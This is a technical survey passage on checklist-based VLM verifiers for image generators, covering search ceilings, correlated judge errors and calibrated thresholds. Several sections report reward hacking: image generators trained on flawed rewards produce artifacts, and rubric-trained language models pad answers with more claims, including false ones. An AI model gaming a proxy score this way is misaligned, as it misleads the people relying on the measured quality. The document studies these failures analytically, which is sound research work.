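Splitting a prompt into small questions may keep a verifier accurate for longer as generators change. VQAScore agreed less with people on images from generators released after the VLM it used. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer on new kinds of images than a question about a whole scene. The original GenEval had already become less accurate with age. Its object detector scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 75.4%, while human annotators scored it at 93.1%. Search results that rely on that detector may therefore understate how many images are correct.

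### Arena-T2I Hard: checklists for long prompts

Real users write much longer prompts than the one about the laptop. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 difficult prompts selected from a public site where people compare image generators. The prompts average about 430 words, and the language model Gemini 3 Pro turns each into about 30 yes-or-no questions. Its instructions require one visual attribute per question and a question for every important detail. A question about an object's attribute must depend on the question of whether that object exists, and a question about a relation between two objects must depend on the existence questions for both.

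The score is the share of questions answered "yes". As in DSG, when a parent question fails, all the questions below it get zero, whatever the judge answers. The VLM judge may also answer "irrelevant" if a question doesn't apply or can't be answered from the image, and this counts as zero too. Ban and colleagues use the checklist both to compare generators and as a reward for training them.

Thirty separate calls per image would take a lot of compute in a large search. Ban and colleagues therefore send the whole list of questions in one call. The resulting answers agreed with those from separate calls 93.8% of the time and were slightly more accurate.

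To test the judges, they generated one image for each of 100 other user prompts and had a person answer all 1,810 questions. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 93.0% and the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. These figures are less impressive given that a judge that always says "yes" would be right on about 72% of the questions with a yes-or-no label. The errors that matter most for a search are false passes, where the judge accepts a wrong detail. The two judges accepted 15% to 19% of the wrong details, and the weaker Qwen3-VL-32B accepted about half. Accuracy may be lower on the 310 difficult prompts, because the test prompts had only about 18 questions each.

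Another test replaced the model that writes the questions with GPT-5.4, which wrote about 43 per prompt. The same judge then scored images from 11 commercial generators on the new lists. Every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. The paper gives the length of the original lists as about 30 questions in its description of the benchmark but about 10 in this test, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from having more questions.

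The two question lists agree less on images for a single prompt than on the ranking of generators, because the ranking averages over hundreds of prompts and differences between the lists largely cancel out. On a single prompt, the two lists' scores for the 11 images had an average correlation of only 0.67. Best-of-N chooses among images for one prompt, so a different list could often change which image it picks. Agreement may be lower still among candidates from one generator, which tend to be more alike than images from 11 different ones.

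### Where errors enter

A checklist can't catch an error that none of its questions cover. If the list for the laptop and the pizza had no question about position, an image with the laptop on the right would pass all four questions. On 160 fairly simple prompts, an automatic check found that DSG's questions covered 96.0% of the facts experts had identified. Kamath and colleagues report that TIFA has more trouble covering everything as prompts combine more elements. Even a complete list covers only what the prompt mentions.

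Some questions have no clear answer. A pizza with pink sauce and a brown crust may or may not count as pink. One example from Cho and colleagues asks whether a sign says "no dogs". The VLM answered yes, but people answered no because they took the question to mean that the sign should say only that. Prompts from real users add requests such as "highly detailed" or "elegant", and people disagree about whether an image meets them. For images from a version of the generator Imagen, PaLI passed 91.1% of the questions from such prompts, while people passed 49.4%.

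A language model can remove some of these questions in advance. *DreamSync* (2023), which trains a generator on its own best images, uses the language model PaLM 2 to filter out questions with several possible answers, such as what color a black and white panda is. It also filters out vague questions, such as those about "a lot of people". This makes the score more reliable, but the verifier no longer checks the parts of the prompt that the removed questions covered.

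The VLM can also answer a clear question wrongly, and how often it does so depends on the subject. In Cho and colleagues' test, PaLI's answers matched people's on 83.6% of questions about color, 67.4% of those about counts and 13.7% of those about written text. On text questions, it almost always answered "yes" if the image contained any writing. PaLI is an old model, but newer ones still have weak spots, and they can score images too low as well as too high. On verbs such as "chasing", Qwen3-VL gave recent generators an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

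Figures on VLM errors can be misleading if they count only one kind of error. Hu and colleagues found that when TIFA's preferred VLM failed an image on a question, the VLM's own error was the cause in less than 25% of cases. This figure doesn't cover wrong details that the VLM accepted, which are the errors that let a search select a bad image.

A second VLM can check the answers. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B to compute both versions of Soft-TIFA on GenEval 2, and has InternVL3.5-38B answer the same questions independently. This can expose mistakes that only one of the models makes, but not a missing question, because both models answer the same list.

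When some questions depend on others, one wrong answer can lose several points. Ban and colleagues give an example with 33 questions about a portrait of the god Vishnu under a peepal tree. When Gemini 3 Flash received the questions one at a time, it answered that the tree was there, that it had green leaves and that sunlight filtered through it. When it received them all together, it answered that there was no peepal tree, so the image also lost the points for the leaves and the sunlight. That one changed answer lowered the score by three points out of 33, or 0.09, which is easily enough to change which of two good candidates wins.

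### Averaging or requiring every item

An average treats all questions as equally important. On a list of 30, an image that fails one question scores 0.97 and an image that fails two scores 0.93. If the one failure is a misspelled brand name on a poster and the two are small background details, the poster with the wrong name still scores higher. The dependency rule helps only when other questions depend on the failed one. No question depends on the position of the laptop, so an image that gets it wrong loses only one point.

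The strict alternative is to score an image 1 if all the answers are right and 0 otherwise. *DreamSync* defines both this absolute score and a mean score. On TIFA's benchmark, the generator SDXL had a mean score of 83.5% and an absolute score of 45.5%. The gap is wider on GenEval 2, where people judged the images. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best result there, with 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

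Independent errors on each atom would produce a gap of about this size. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with three atoms would be fully right 62% of the time and one with ten atoms 20% of the time. Averaged over GenEval 2's prompt lengths, the rate would be 38%, close to the measured figure.

Requiring an image to pass every question prevents the passes from masking a serious failure, but it gives the search little guidance on long prompts. Ban and colleagues show an image from the strongest generator in their comparison that failed about 17 of its 74 questions. If every candidate for a prompt fails at least one question, all of them get a strict score of zero and the search cannot rank them. The VLM's errors also accumulate as the checklist grows. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of the details that are present, independently of each other, a perfect image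 would pass every question on a 30-question checklist only 40% of the time.

The geometric mean is one compromise, since a clear failure lowers the score sharply but images that all have some fault still get different scores. *DreamSync* uses another. It generates eight candidates per prompt, discards those with a mean score below 0.9 or a low score from a model that rates visual beauty, and picks the most beautiful of the rest. On any list of 11 or more questions, an image can fail one and still meet the 0.9 threshold. The checklist doesn't affect the choice among the remaining images, so an image with a wrong detail beats a faultless one if the beauty model scores it higher.

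## What selection does to a verifier's mistakes

A VLM judge that is accurate on ordinary images can still be wrong about most of the images it selects. A search returns an image that the judge passed or scored highly. When correct images are rare, the wrong images that pass can outnumber the correct ones that pass. For a simple verifier, the size of this effect follows from how often the generator is right, how often the verifier passes a correct image, and how often it passes a wrong one.

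### The ceiling for a pass/fail verifier

Suppose that a share $p$ of a generator's images for some prompt is correct. The verifier passes a correct image with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, the rate of false passes. A random image then passes with probability

$$q = pt + (1-p)f$$

and the correct share of the passing images is $pt/q$.

Best-of-N draws $N$ images independently and breaks ties at random, which leaves two cases:

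- At least one image passes. This happens with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, and the search returns a random passing image, which is correct with probability $pt/q$.
- No image passes. This happens with probability $(1-q)^N$, and the search returns a random failed image, which is correct with probability $p(1-t)/(1-q)$.

Together they give the accuracy of the returned image:

$$A_N = \big[1-(1-q)^N\big]\frac{pt}{q} + (1-q)^{N-1}\,p(1-t)$$

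This is the two-level case of a result that Iyengar (2026) proves for any number of score levels in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. As $N$ grows, $(1-q)^N$ shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off at $pt/q$. Drawing more images makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change the share of passing images that are correct.

The table uses invented values, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, for an easy prompt with $p = 0.5$ and a hard one with $p = 0.05$.

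| Images drawn | Accuracy, easy prompt | Accuracy, hard prompt | Chance that the hard prompt's pool holds a correct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 86% | 15% | 19% |
| 16 | 90% | 31% | 56% |
| 64 | 90% | 33% | 96% |
| No limit | 90% | 33% | 100% |

With 64 images, the hard prompt's pool almost always contains a correct image, but the search returns a wrong one two-thirds of the time. The verifier is the same in both columns, but the ceilings differ because the hard prompt has 19 wrong images for every correct one. At that ratio, a 10% false-pass rate lets through twice as many wrong images as correct ones.

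Written as odds, the ceiling is a simple product:

$$\frac{A_\infty}{1-A_\infty} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Here $t/f$ is 9.5, so a pass turns even odds that an image is correct into 9.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 into 1 to 2. False passes do more harm than false rejections. Halving $f$ to 0.05 raises the hard prompt's ceiling from 33% to 50%, while raising $t$ to 1 raises it only to 34%. If the verifier rejects a correct image, the search can draw another, but drawing more images doesn't reveal which of the passing ones are wrong.

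Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for computer programs resampled until one passes a set of tests. They checked the passing programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. For several weaker language models, the accuracy ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could match it. The experiments covered only code, but the argument for the ceiling doesn't depend on the subject. In the invented example, a better generator that gets the hard prompt right on 40% of first tries stays ahead of the weaker one at any $N$.

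The false-pass rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared 17 language models on one coding benchmark and found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes. Their passing programs were still correct more often, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because they wrote fewer wrong programs. If images behave the same way, a VLM judge tested on an old generator's images will let through more of a new generator's mistakes than the test suggests.

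The formula assumes independent images, but searches that branch during denoising often produce near-copies. A hundred near-copies offer less variety to select from than a hundred independent images.

### A checklist is weakest against near misses

This example, also with invented numbers, uses a checklist of ten questions. The VLM confirms 98% of the details that are present. Of the images, 1% are fully correct and 30% have exactly one wrong detail, which the VLM accepts 10% of the time. The VLM's errors on different questions are independent.

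A fully correct image gets a perfect score with probability $0.98^{10} = 0.817$, so correct perfect scorers make up 0.82% of all images. An image with one wrong detail gets a perfect score with probability $0.98^9 \times 0.10 = 0.083$, and such images make up 2.50% of the total. The correct share of the perfect scorers is therefore

$$\frac{0.82}{0.82 + 2.50} \approx 25\%.$$

This leaves out the 69% of images with two or more wrong details, which rarely get a perfect score. If all of them had exactly two, the share would fall to 21%.

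A search through 100 images finds at least one with a perfect score about 97% of the time, but three out of four images with perfect scores are wrong. The search still makes a correct result about 25 times as likely as a single draw does. Averaging the answers works the same as requiring every answer to be "yes", because only images with perfect scores reach the top score under either rule.

The checklist separates a correct image from one with a single wrong detail only as well as its one question about that detail does. The correct image is 9.8 times as likely to get a perfect score, which is the 0.98 chance that the question passes a correct detail divided by the 0.10 chance that it passes a wrong one. The other nine questions cancel out because both images have those details right. Against an image with two wrong details the ratio is 96, so the checklist is very good at removing images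 with several independent faults.

Suppose the VLM always misses this kind of error, for example because it can't tell left from right. An image with one wrong detail then gets a perfect score with probability 0.83, and such images make up 25% of the total. Only about 3% of the images with perfect scores are correct, so the search has raised accuracy from 1% to 3%, and drawing more images will not raise it further.

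### More questions repeat shared errors

One remedy might be to ask about each detail twice, in different words, and count it as present only if both answers are "yes". If the two answers' errors are independent, a wrong detail passes 1% of the time instead of 10%, and the share of images with perfect scores that are correct rises from 25% to 76%.

But the 10% could also mean that one wrong image in ten shows the detail in a way the VLM always misreads. The second question then gets the same wrong answer as the first, and the share stays at about 25%. The two cases look identical in a test that asks each question once.

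Questions to a single VLM are probably closer to the second case, since the VLM answers all of them from the same image with the same weights. If it overlooks a half-hidden apple, it will miscount in every answer about the number of apples. These consistent answers look like strong evidence but come from a single mistake.

Iyengar measured how much eight language models shared errors when judging answers to mathematics problems. A single judgment accepted about half of the wrong answers. If errors were independent, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight models, but a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were. Replacing a single judgment with a majority vote over nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The accuracy of the selected answers hardly changed.

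More votes can even lower the ceiling. In one of Iyengar's constructed examples, 40% of the candidates are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. It has a 75% chance of accepting each answer in one group, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other wrong answers. A single judgment therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers on average. A majority vote over very many judgments accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer in the first group, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In general, voting lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

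Voting helps when the errors are mostly random. On a set of difficult science questions, using nine judgments instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates, raised the accuracy of the selected answer by 4.8 points. These were text tasks, and the judges were eight different models. One VLM's answers to several questions probably share more errors than those judgments did. Even separate VLMs share some errors. In Bhatnagar's study, other VLM judges also tended to accept the wrong images that the verifier had picked.

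### When more images make the choice worse

With a pass/fail verifier, accuracy rises as the pool of images grows and then levels off at a ceiling, as long as correct images pass more often than wrong ones. The same happens with a coarse rating that produces many ties at the top. With a continuous score, such as the probability of "Yes" or the geometric mean of ten probabilities, accuracy may not level off in this way. A larger pool keeps turning up higher scores, so the selected image comes from further into the top tail, and accuracy comes to depend on how many of the images there are correct.

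The invented example below has three score levels.

| Score | Share of all images | Correct share at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 10% |
| High | 20% | 80% |
| Low | 79% | 5% |

A single random image is correct 20% of the time. A batch of 16 usually includes an image with a high score but none with the top score, and the highest-scoring image is correct 68% of the time. With larger batches, the verifier's score keeps rising while accuracy falls to 47% with 64 images, 15% with 256, and 10% with 1,000, half the accuracy of a single random image.

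An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. In this example, a random correct image scores higher than a random wrong one 87% of the time, counting ties as half, so the verifier has an AUROC of 87. The flaw affects one image in a hundred, so it hardly changes the AUROC, but a pool of 256 images contains at least one affected image 92% of the time.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general rule for cases where each answer is either right or wrong. Turn the continuous score into a pass/fail test by setting a threshold, and plot $t$ against $f$ for every possible threshold. The result is the ROC curve, written $T(f)$. A strict threshold gives a point near the origin, where almost nothing passes. For a smooth curve that starts at the origin, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to

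$$A_\infty = \frac{p\,T'(0)}{p\,T'(0) + (1-p)}$$

where $T'(0)$ is the slope of the curve at the origin. This is the pass/fail ceiling again, with $t/f$ measured at the strictest thresholds. The rest of the curve has no influence on the limit.

They also prove that accuracy can't fall with $N$ if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. When the curve is concave, an image with a higher score is always at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. The example breaks this condition at the top level, where the chance of being correct drops from 80% to 10%.

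A verifier's accuracy in a small search is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a large one. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a score's accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as the number of samples $N$ grows, other scores can match its accuracy almost exactly up to any chosen $N$ and then approach 0% or 100%. They saw a milder form of this on school mathematics problems, where verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples but different accuracies with many. Comparing image verifiers at four or eight candidates could mislead in the same way.

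A scoring method's highest-scoring answers can be reliable on one task and unreliable on another. Iyengar selected the answers with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers. This gave 86% to 93% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions, it gave only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judgment.

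### The winner's curse and where to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains the decline through the winner's curse. In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has probably estimated too high. Similarly, the highest score in a large pool probably overstates quality.

In one experiment, a language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy score used for the search equaled the true score except among the top few percent of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. As the number of samples grew, the true quality of the chosen response rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N, which gives less weight to the highest scores, did about 10% better than best-of-N from around 50 samples on. It chooses response $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda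 r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the response's proxy score. The choice is random at $\lambda = 0$ and nearly the same as best-of-N when $\lambda$ is large. Because the experiment fixed the flaw in advance, it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such flaws are. True quality also fell in some tests with small reward models trained on labels with 25% noise.

According to the same paper, true quality changes direction at most once as $N$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using samples with both proxy and true scores, and stops the search there.

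The statement is too broad, because quality can change direction more than once as the number of images grows. Suppose that, in the three-level example, one image in 10,000 scores above the top level, and that these images are always correct. Accuracy then rises to about 68%, falls to about 15% at 400 or 500 images, and rises again to about 67% at 10,000. Finding the right place to stop also takes many labels, since a set of 1,000 labeled images for a prompt has only about ten in the top 1%.

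### Controlling the error of the selected image

A system can also lower its error by returning nothing when no image scores above a threshold. That threshold has to suit the images the search selects, and one tested on single images may not suit them.

Suppose that half the prompts are like the easy one in the first table and half are like the hard one. If the system draws one image per prompt, 78% of the images that pass are correct. If it draws up to 16 per prompt and returns the first that passes, only 63% of the returned images are correct, even though the verifier and its threshold are the same. An image for a hard prompt passes only 14% of the time, so with one draw per prompt, hard prompts supply a small share of the passing images. With up to 16 draws, 91% of hard prompts yield a passing image, and two thirds of those images are wrong.

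Stroebl and colleagues observed this with code. The share of wrong programs among those returned rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks passed early and left the hard ones for later attempts. They then scored each correct program as 1, each false pass as −4 and returning nothing as 0. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with no penalty for computation.

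Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, measured the effect on images generated by FLUX.1-dev from 800 GenEval 2 prompts, using half the prompts to set the threshold and half for testing. The verifier was geometric-mean Soft-TIFA with Qwen2.5-VL, and the evaluator used the same formula and questions with Qwen3-VL. They defined loss as one minus the evaluator's score and set a target average loss of at most 0.30.

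They first set the threshold on single images. On the test prompts, single images that passed had an average loss of 0.211. When a search returned the first passing image out of up to 16, the average loss was 0.310. The search returned images for a different mix of prompts, which added 0.108 to the loss. The choice of image within each prompt made almost no difference.

When the search returned the highest-scoring image instead of the first that passed, the same change in prompts again added 0.108 to the loss, but choosing the best-scoring image reduced it by 0.094, leaving a final loss of 0.225. The reduction was 0.051 with 4 images and 0.069 with 8. Up to 16 images, a higher Soft-TIFA score still meant a better image on average, with no sign of the decline in the three-level example. However, the evaluator was a VLM from the same family, so it may have missed some of the same errors.

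Their remedy, called SHIP, runs the whole search on the calibration prompts and evaluates only the images it returns. It then picks the loosest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\hat R(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le 0.30$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average loss of the $n$ returned images and $\delta = 0.10$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The square root is a safety margin, about 0.08 for 175 images. For a formal guarantee, Yin and colleagues fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide $\delta$ among them.

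With SHIP, the loss fell from 0.310 to 0.162, but the share of prompts that received any image fell from 57% to 44%. People who checked the returned images found at least one wrong or uncertain detail in 28% of them, compared with 38% without SHIP. The improvement in loss is smaller when SHIP is compared with a threshold set on one image per prompt instead of all 16, which already gave a loss of 0.196. The 95% interval around 0.310 includes the target of 0.30.

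The system does much worse on some prompts than its average suggests. For prompts with nine or ten details, it returned an image only 5% of the time, and those images had an average loss of 0.398. In a related test with eight candidates, the returned images failed 4% of questions about object presence, 30% about counts, 48% about positions and 71% about actions. The last figure is probably too high, because Qwen3-VL is much stricter than people about actions. But the pattern fits the calculation for checklists, where the remaining errors are on the questions the verifier answers least reliably.

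Yin and colleagues also looked for score thresholds for ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and VQAScore in best-of-4 searches, but found none that met the target. For the preference models, one likely reason is that they are trained to compare images for the same prompt, so a given score doesn't mean the same thing for different prompts. This makes them unsuitable for deciding whether to return an image, but best-of-N only needs to rank the images for one prompt. The test also favored Soft-TIFA because the evaluator used Soft-TIFA's formula and questions.

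## Images that pass every question and still fail as pictures

A VLM can answer every question on a checklist correctly and still pass a picture that nobody would want. For the prompt "a woman holding a tennis racket", the questions might be whether there is a woman, whether there is a tennis racket, and whether she is holding it. If the generator draws a woman with three arms and a racket with two heads, the VLM can fairly answer "yes" to all three, because the checklist doesn't cover the number of arms or racket heads.

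### What a checklist leaves out

People who write prompts take for granted that a woman has two arms, that solid objects don't pass through each other, and that light has a source. A list made from the prompt leaves these out, and most of its questions ask whether a requested thing is present. Counts are a partial exception, because an image with three apples fails a question about two apples, and a prompt that rules something out, such as "without a banana", can produce a question about absence. But a stray knife on the plate doesn't lower the image's score. The dependency rule doesn't help either, since a racket with two heads passes the question of whether there is a racket.

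If such faults are unrelated to the checklist score, search doesn't change how common they are. When 40% of a generator's images for a prompt have a structural fault, about 40% of the selected images will too, however many candidates the search draws. But if 30% of the faulty images get a perfect score and only 20% of the intact ones do, half of the images with perfect scores are faulty. If the two rates are swapped, about 31% are faulty. Either direction is plausible. Fitting every requested object into one image gives the objects more chances to fuse, which would raise the share of faulty images, but a badly distorted racket may also fail the question about the racket, which would lower it.

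### Artifacts under every reward

The most direct evidence on this blind spot comes from training, not search. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open image generator Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the generator draws images, a scorer called the reward rates them, and training makes highly rated images more likely. They trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the smaller one, they describe three passes over a set of prompts, or about 3,000 steps. They compared four rewards:

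- HPS, a scalar preference model and a predecessor of HPSv3
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and GDino together

Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measures. Training on GDino or ORM raised those scores but lowered scores for human preference and beauty. Training on HPS raised preference and beauty scores but worsened results on objects and meaning, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. VQAScore, which Hong and colleagues tracked but didn't train on, didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains.

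The HPS reward led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. But Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts under all four rewards, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Despite these artifacts, training often raised realism ratings. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate realism on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. The small generator's rating rose from 0.355 before training to between 0.410 and 0.481 after it, depending on the reward. The large generator's rating fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS and 0.517 with GDino, and rose slightly with the other two rewards. The results for artifacts were more consistent, as none of the rewards noticeably reduced them. The generators could earn higher scores without learning to draw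 intact objects, so the rewards did little to encourage it.

Unlike best-of-N search, training changes the generator, which can then produce images it would rarely have made before. The artifacts in this experiment therefore don't show how often a search would return a broken image.

### Which scorers notice a broken image

A second test by Hong and colleagues is directly relevant to search because it scores fixed images. They collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but human annotators found artifacts in only one. A scorer got 1 point for rating the artifact-free image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating it lower.

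| Scorer | What it is | Intact image higher | Tie | Broken image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | VLM fine-tuned to rate images | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| GDino | object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | VLM fine-tuned to judge match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | preference model | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
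| DeQA | image quality model | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | beauty model | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | image quality model | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of cases. HPS and DeQA are within that range, so preference models can be as bad at detecting artifacts as VLMs are. The beauty model and MANIQA did worse than guessing, as they tended to score the broken image higher. ImageReward did best but still scored the broken image higher in almost a third of the pairs.

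When the scorers failed, they either gave both images the same score or scored the one with the artifact higher. ORM tied the images in 149 pairs. In the examples that Hong and colleagues print, it gave 1.0 to both images of rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, and 0.0 to both images of a bird above a pair of scissors. These ties look like the saturation that affects VQAScore, and they would also be expected from a scorer that checks only the match with the prompt. When ORM's scores differed, the intact image scored higher in 39 of 53 pairs, or 74%. The figure was 78% for UnifiedReward and 68% for ImageReward. The two VLM scorers therefore tied the images more often than they scored the one with the artifact higher.

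In best-of-N, a tie leaves the choice between an intact and a broken image to chance, but a verifier that scores broken images higher selects them more often as the pool grows. HPS, which never tied, scored the broken image higher in all four printed examples. ORM also made this error on "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", giving the intact image 0.60 and the broken one 1.0.

This test included neither a question-decomposition verifier nor VQAScore. Of the verifiers tested, ORM is the closest to a single question about the whole prompt. A checklist for the handbag and the toaster would probably have one question for each object and one for their positions, and both images could pass all three. A checklist would therefore most likely produce ties too, but nobody measured this.

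### A question about artifacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to ask a VLM about the artifacts. Their ArtifactReward gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and a yes-or-no question about whether it contains artifacts, then reads the probability of "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} = \sigma(\log p_{\text{no}} - \log p_{\text{yes}})$$

This is VQAScore's method with a different question, and a high score means that the VLM sees no artifact. The VLM itself gets no further training. Instead, an automatic procedure improves the wording of the question, using about 200 labeled images:

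1. Start with a short question about whether anything in the image looks unrealistic.
2. Put the question to the VLM for every labeled image and collect the wrong answers.
3. Have a language model examine samples of these errors and rewrite the question.
4. Score each version by the probability the VLM gives to the correct labels, keep the best versions and repeat.

The final question lists specific faults, such as irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. But it doesn't include the image's prompt, so the VLM can't determine whether a bear's head on a human body is a mistake or was requested.

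ArtifactReward preferred the intact image in 161 of the 202 pairs (an accuracy of 0.80). Hong and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the original question, so it is unclear how much the rewording helped. They also don't state whether the test pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question. If the two sets overlapped, 0.80 is probably too high.

The effect on training was large. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE, without and with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a question-answering VLM.

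| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Beauty, 1B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 |

Realism improved in every row, and the small generator's images also matched their prompts slightly better. Beauty ratings fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the images lost some of their exaggerated color. All the ratings come from automatic evaluators, and Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators' images. On a second benchmark with different automatic evaluators, ArtifactReward again helped in most settings, but the large generator trained on HPS and GDino scored slightly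 lower for visual quality when ArtifactReward was added.

These results suggest that VLMs can detect many artifacts when asked about them. In a search, the same question could be an extra checklist item or a veto. A pass/fail test that passed 80% of intact images and 20% of broken ones would also have an accuracy of 0.80 on such pairs. If 60% of the candidates were intact, the test would raise that share to 86% among the images that passed, but one in seven of those would still be broken.

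Other VLMs differ widely in how readily they report artifacts. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs on 950 images with 3,681 human-written multiple-choice questions. The strongest model detected artifacts in 99.37% of the images that had them. But it answered all four questions about an image's artifacts correctly for only 53.26% of those images, so it often detected that something was wrong without correctly identifying what. Models that detected more artifacts also tended to report them in clean images, while models that raised few false alarms missed many real artifacts.

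False alarms again do less harm to a search than misses. A judge that detects 99.4% of artifacts but also rejects 70% of clean images still passes a clean image 50 times as often as a broken one. However, the artifacts in that benchmark are obvious, and a long search would tend to end up with artifacts that the judge can't detect.

### When the checklist score and overall quality part ways

A more accurate judge doesn't fix a checklist that leaves out something important. The clearest measurements of this problem come from work on text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This setup is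 close to a question-decomposition verifier, although the optimization pressure again came from training rather than search.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes of failure. One is a judge that credits criteria the response doesn't meet. To measure this, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

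Many of these errors came from the wording of the criteria. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. Atomic questions, like those in DSG, should prevent much of this when the judge is checking images. In another 35%, the judge credited the response with something it didn't say. The rest were loose matches, such as a response on the right topic that lacked the required claim.

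The other cause is the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the better judge, then had the three stronger models compare its responses from before and after training. When given the rubric, the three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Training with the better judge instead of GPT-4o-mini cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects but did not eliminate it.

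The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or on whether a claim was true. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about faults or truth that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Rubrics written by physicians also favored presence, with 76.1% of the weight. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The evidence is correlational, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

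Image checklists have the same imbalance, but the consequences may be milder. An image has a fixed size, unlike a text response, which can always be made longer. A checklist made from the prompt also gives no credit for objects nobody requested, so clutter alone doesn't raise the score. The more likely problem is that the search keeps selecting images for their requested details and leaves anatomy and layout to chance.

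### Motion between the frames

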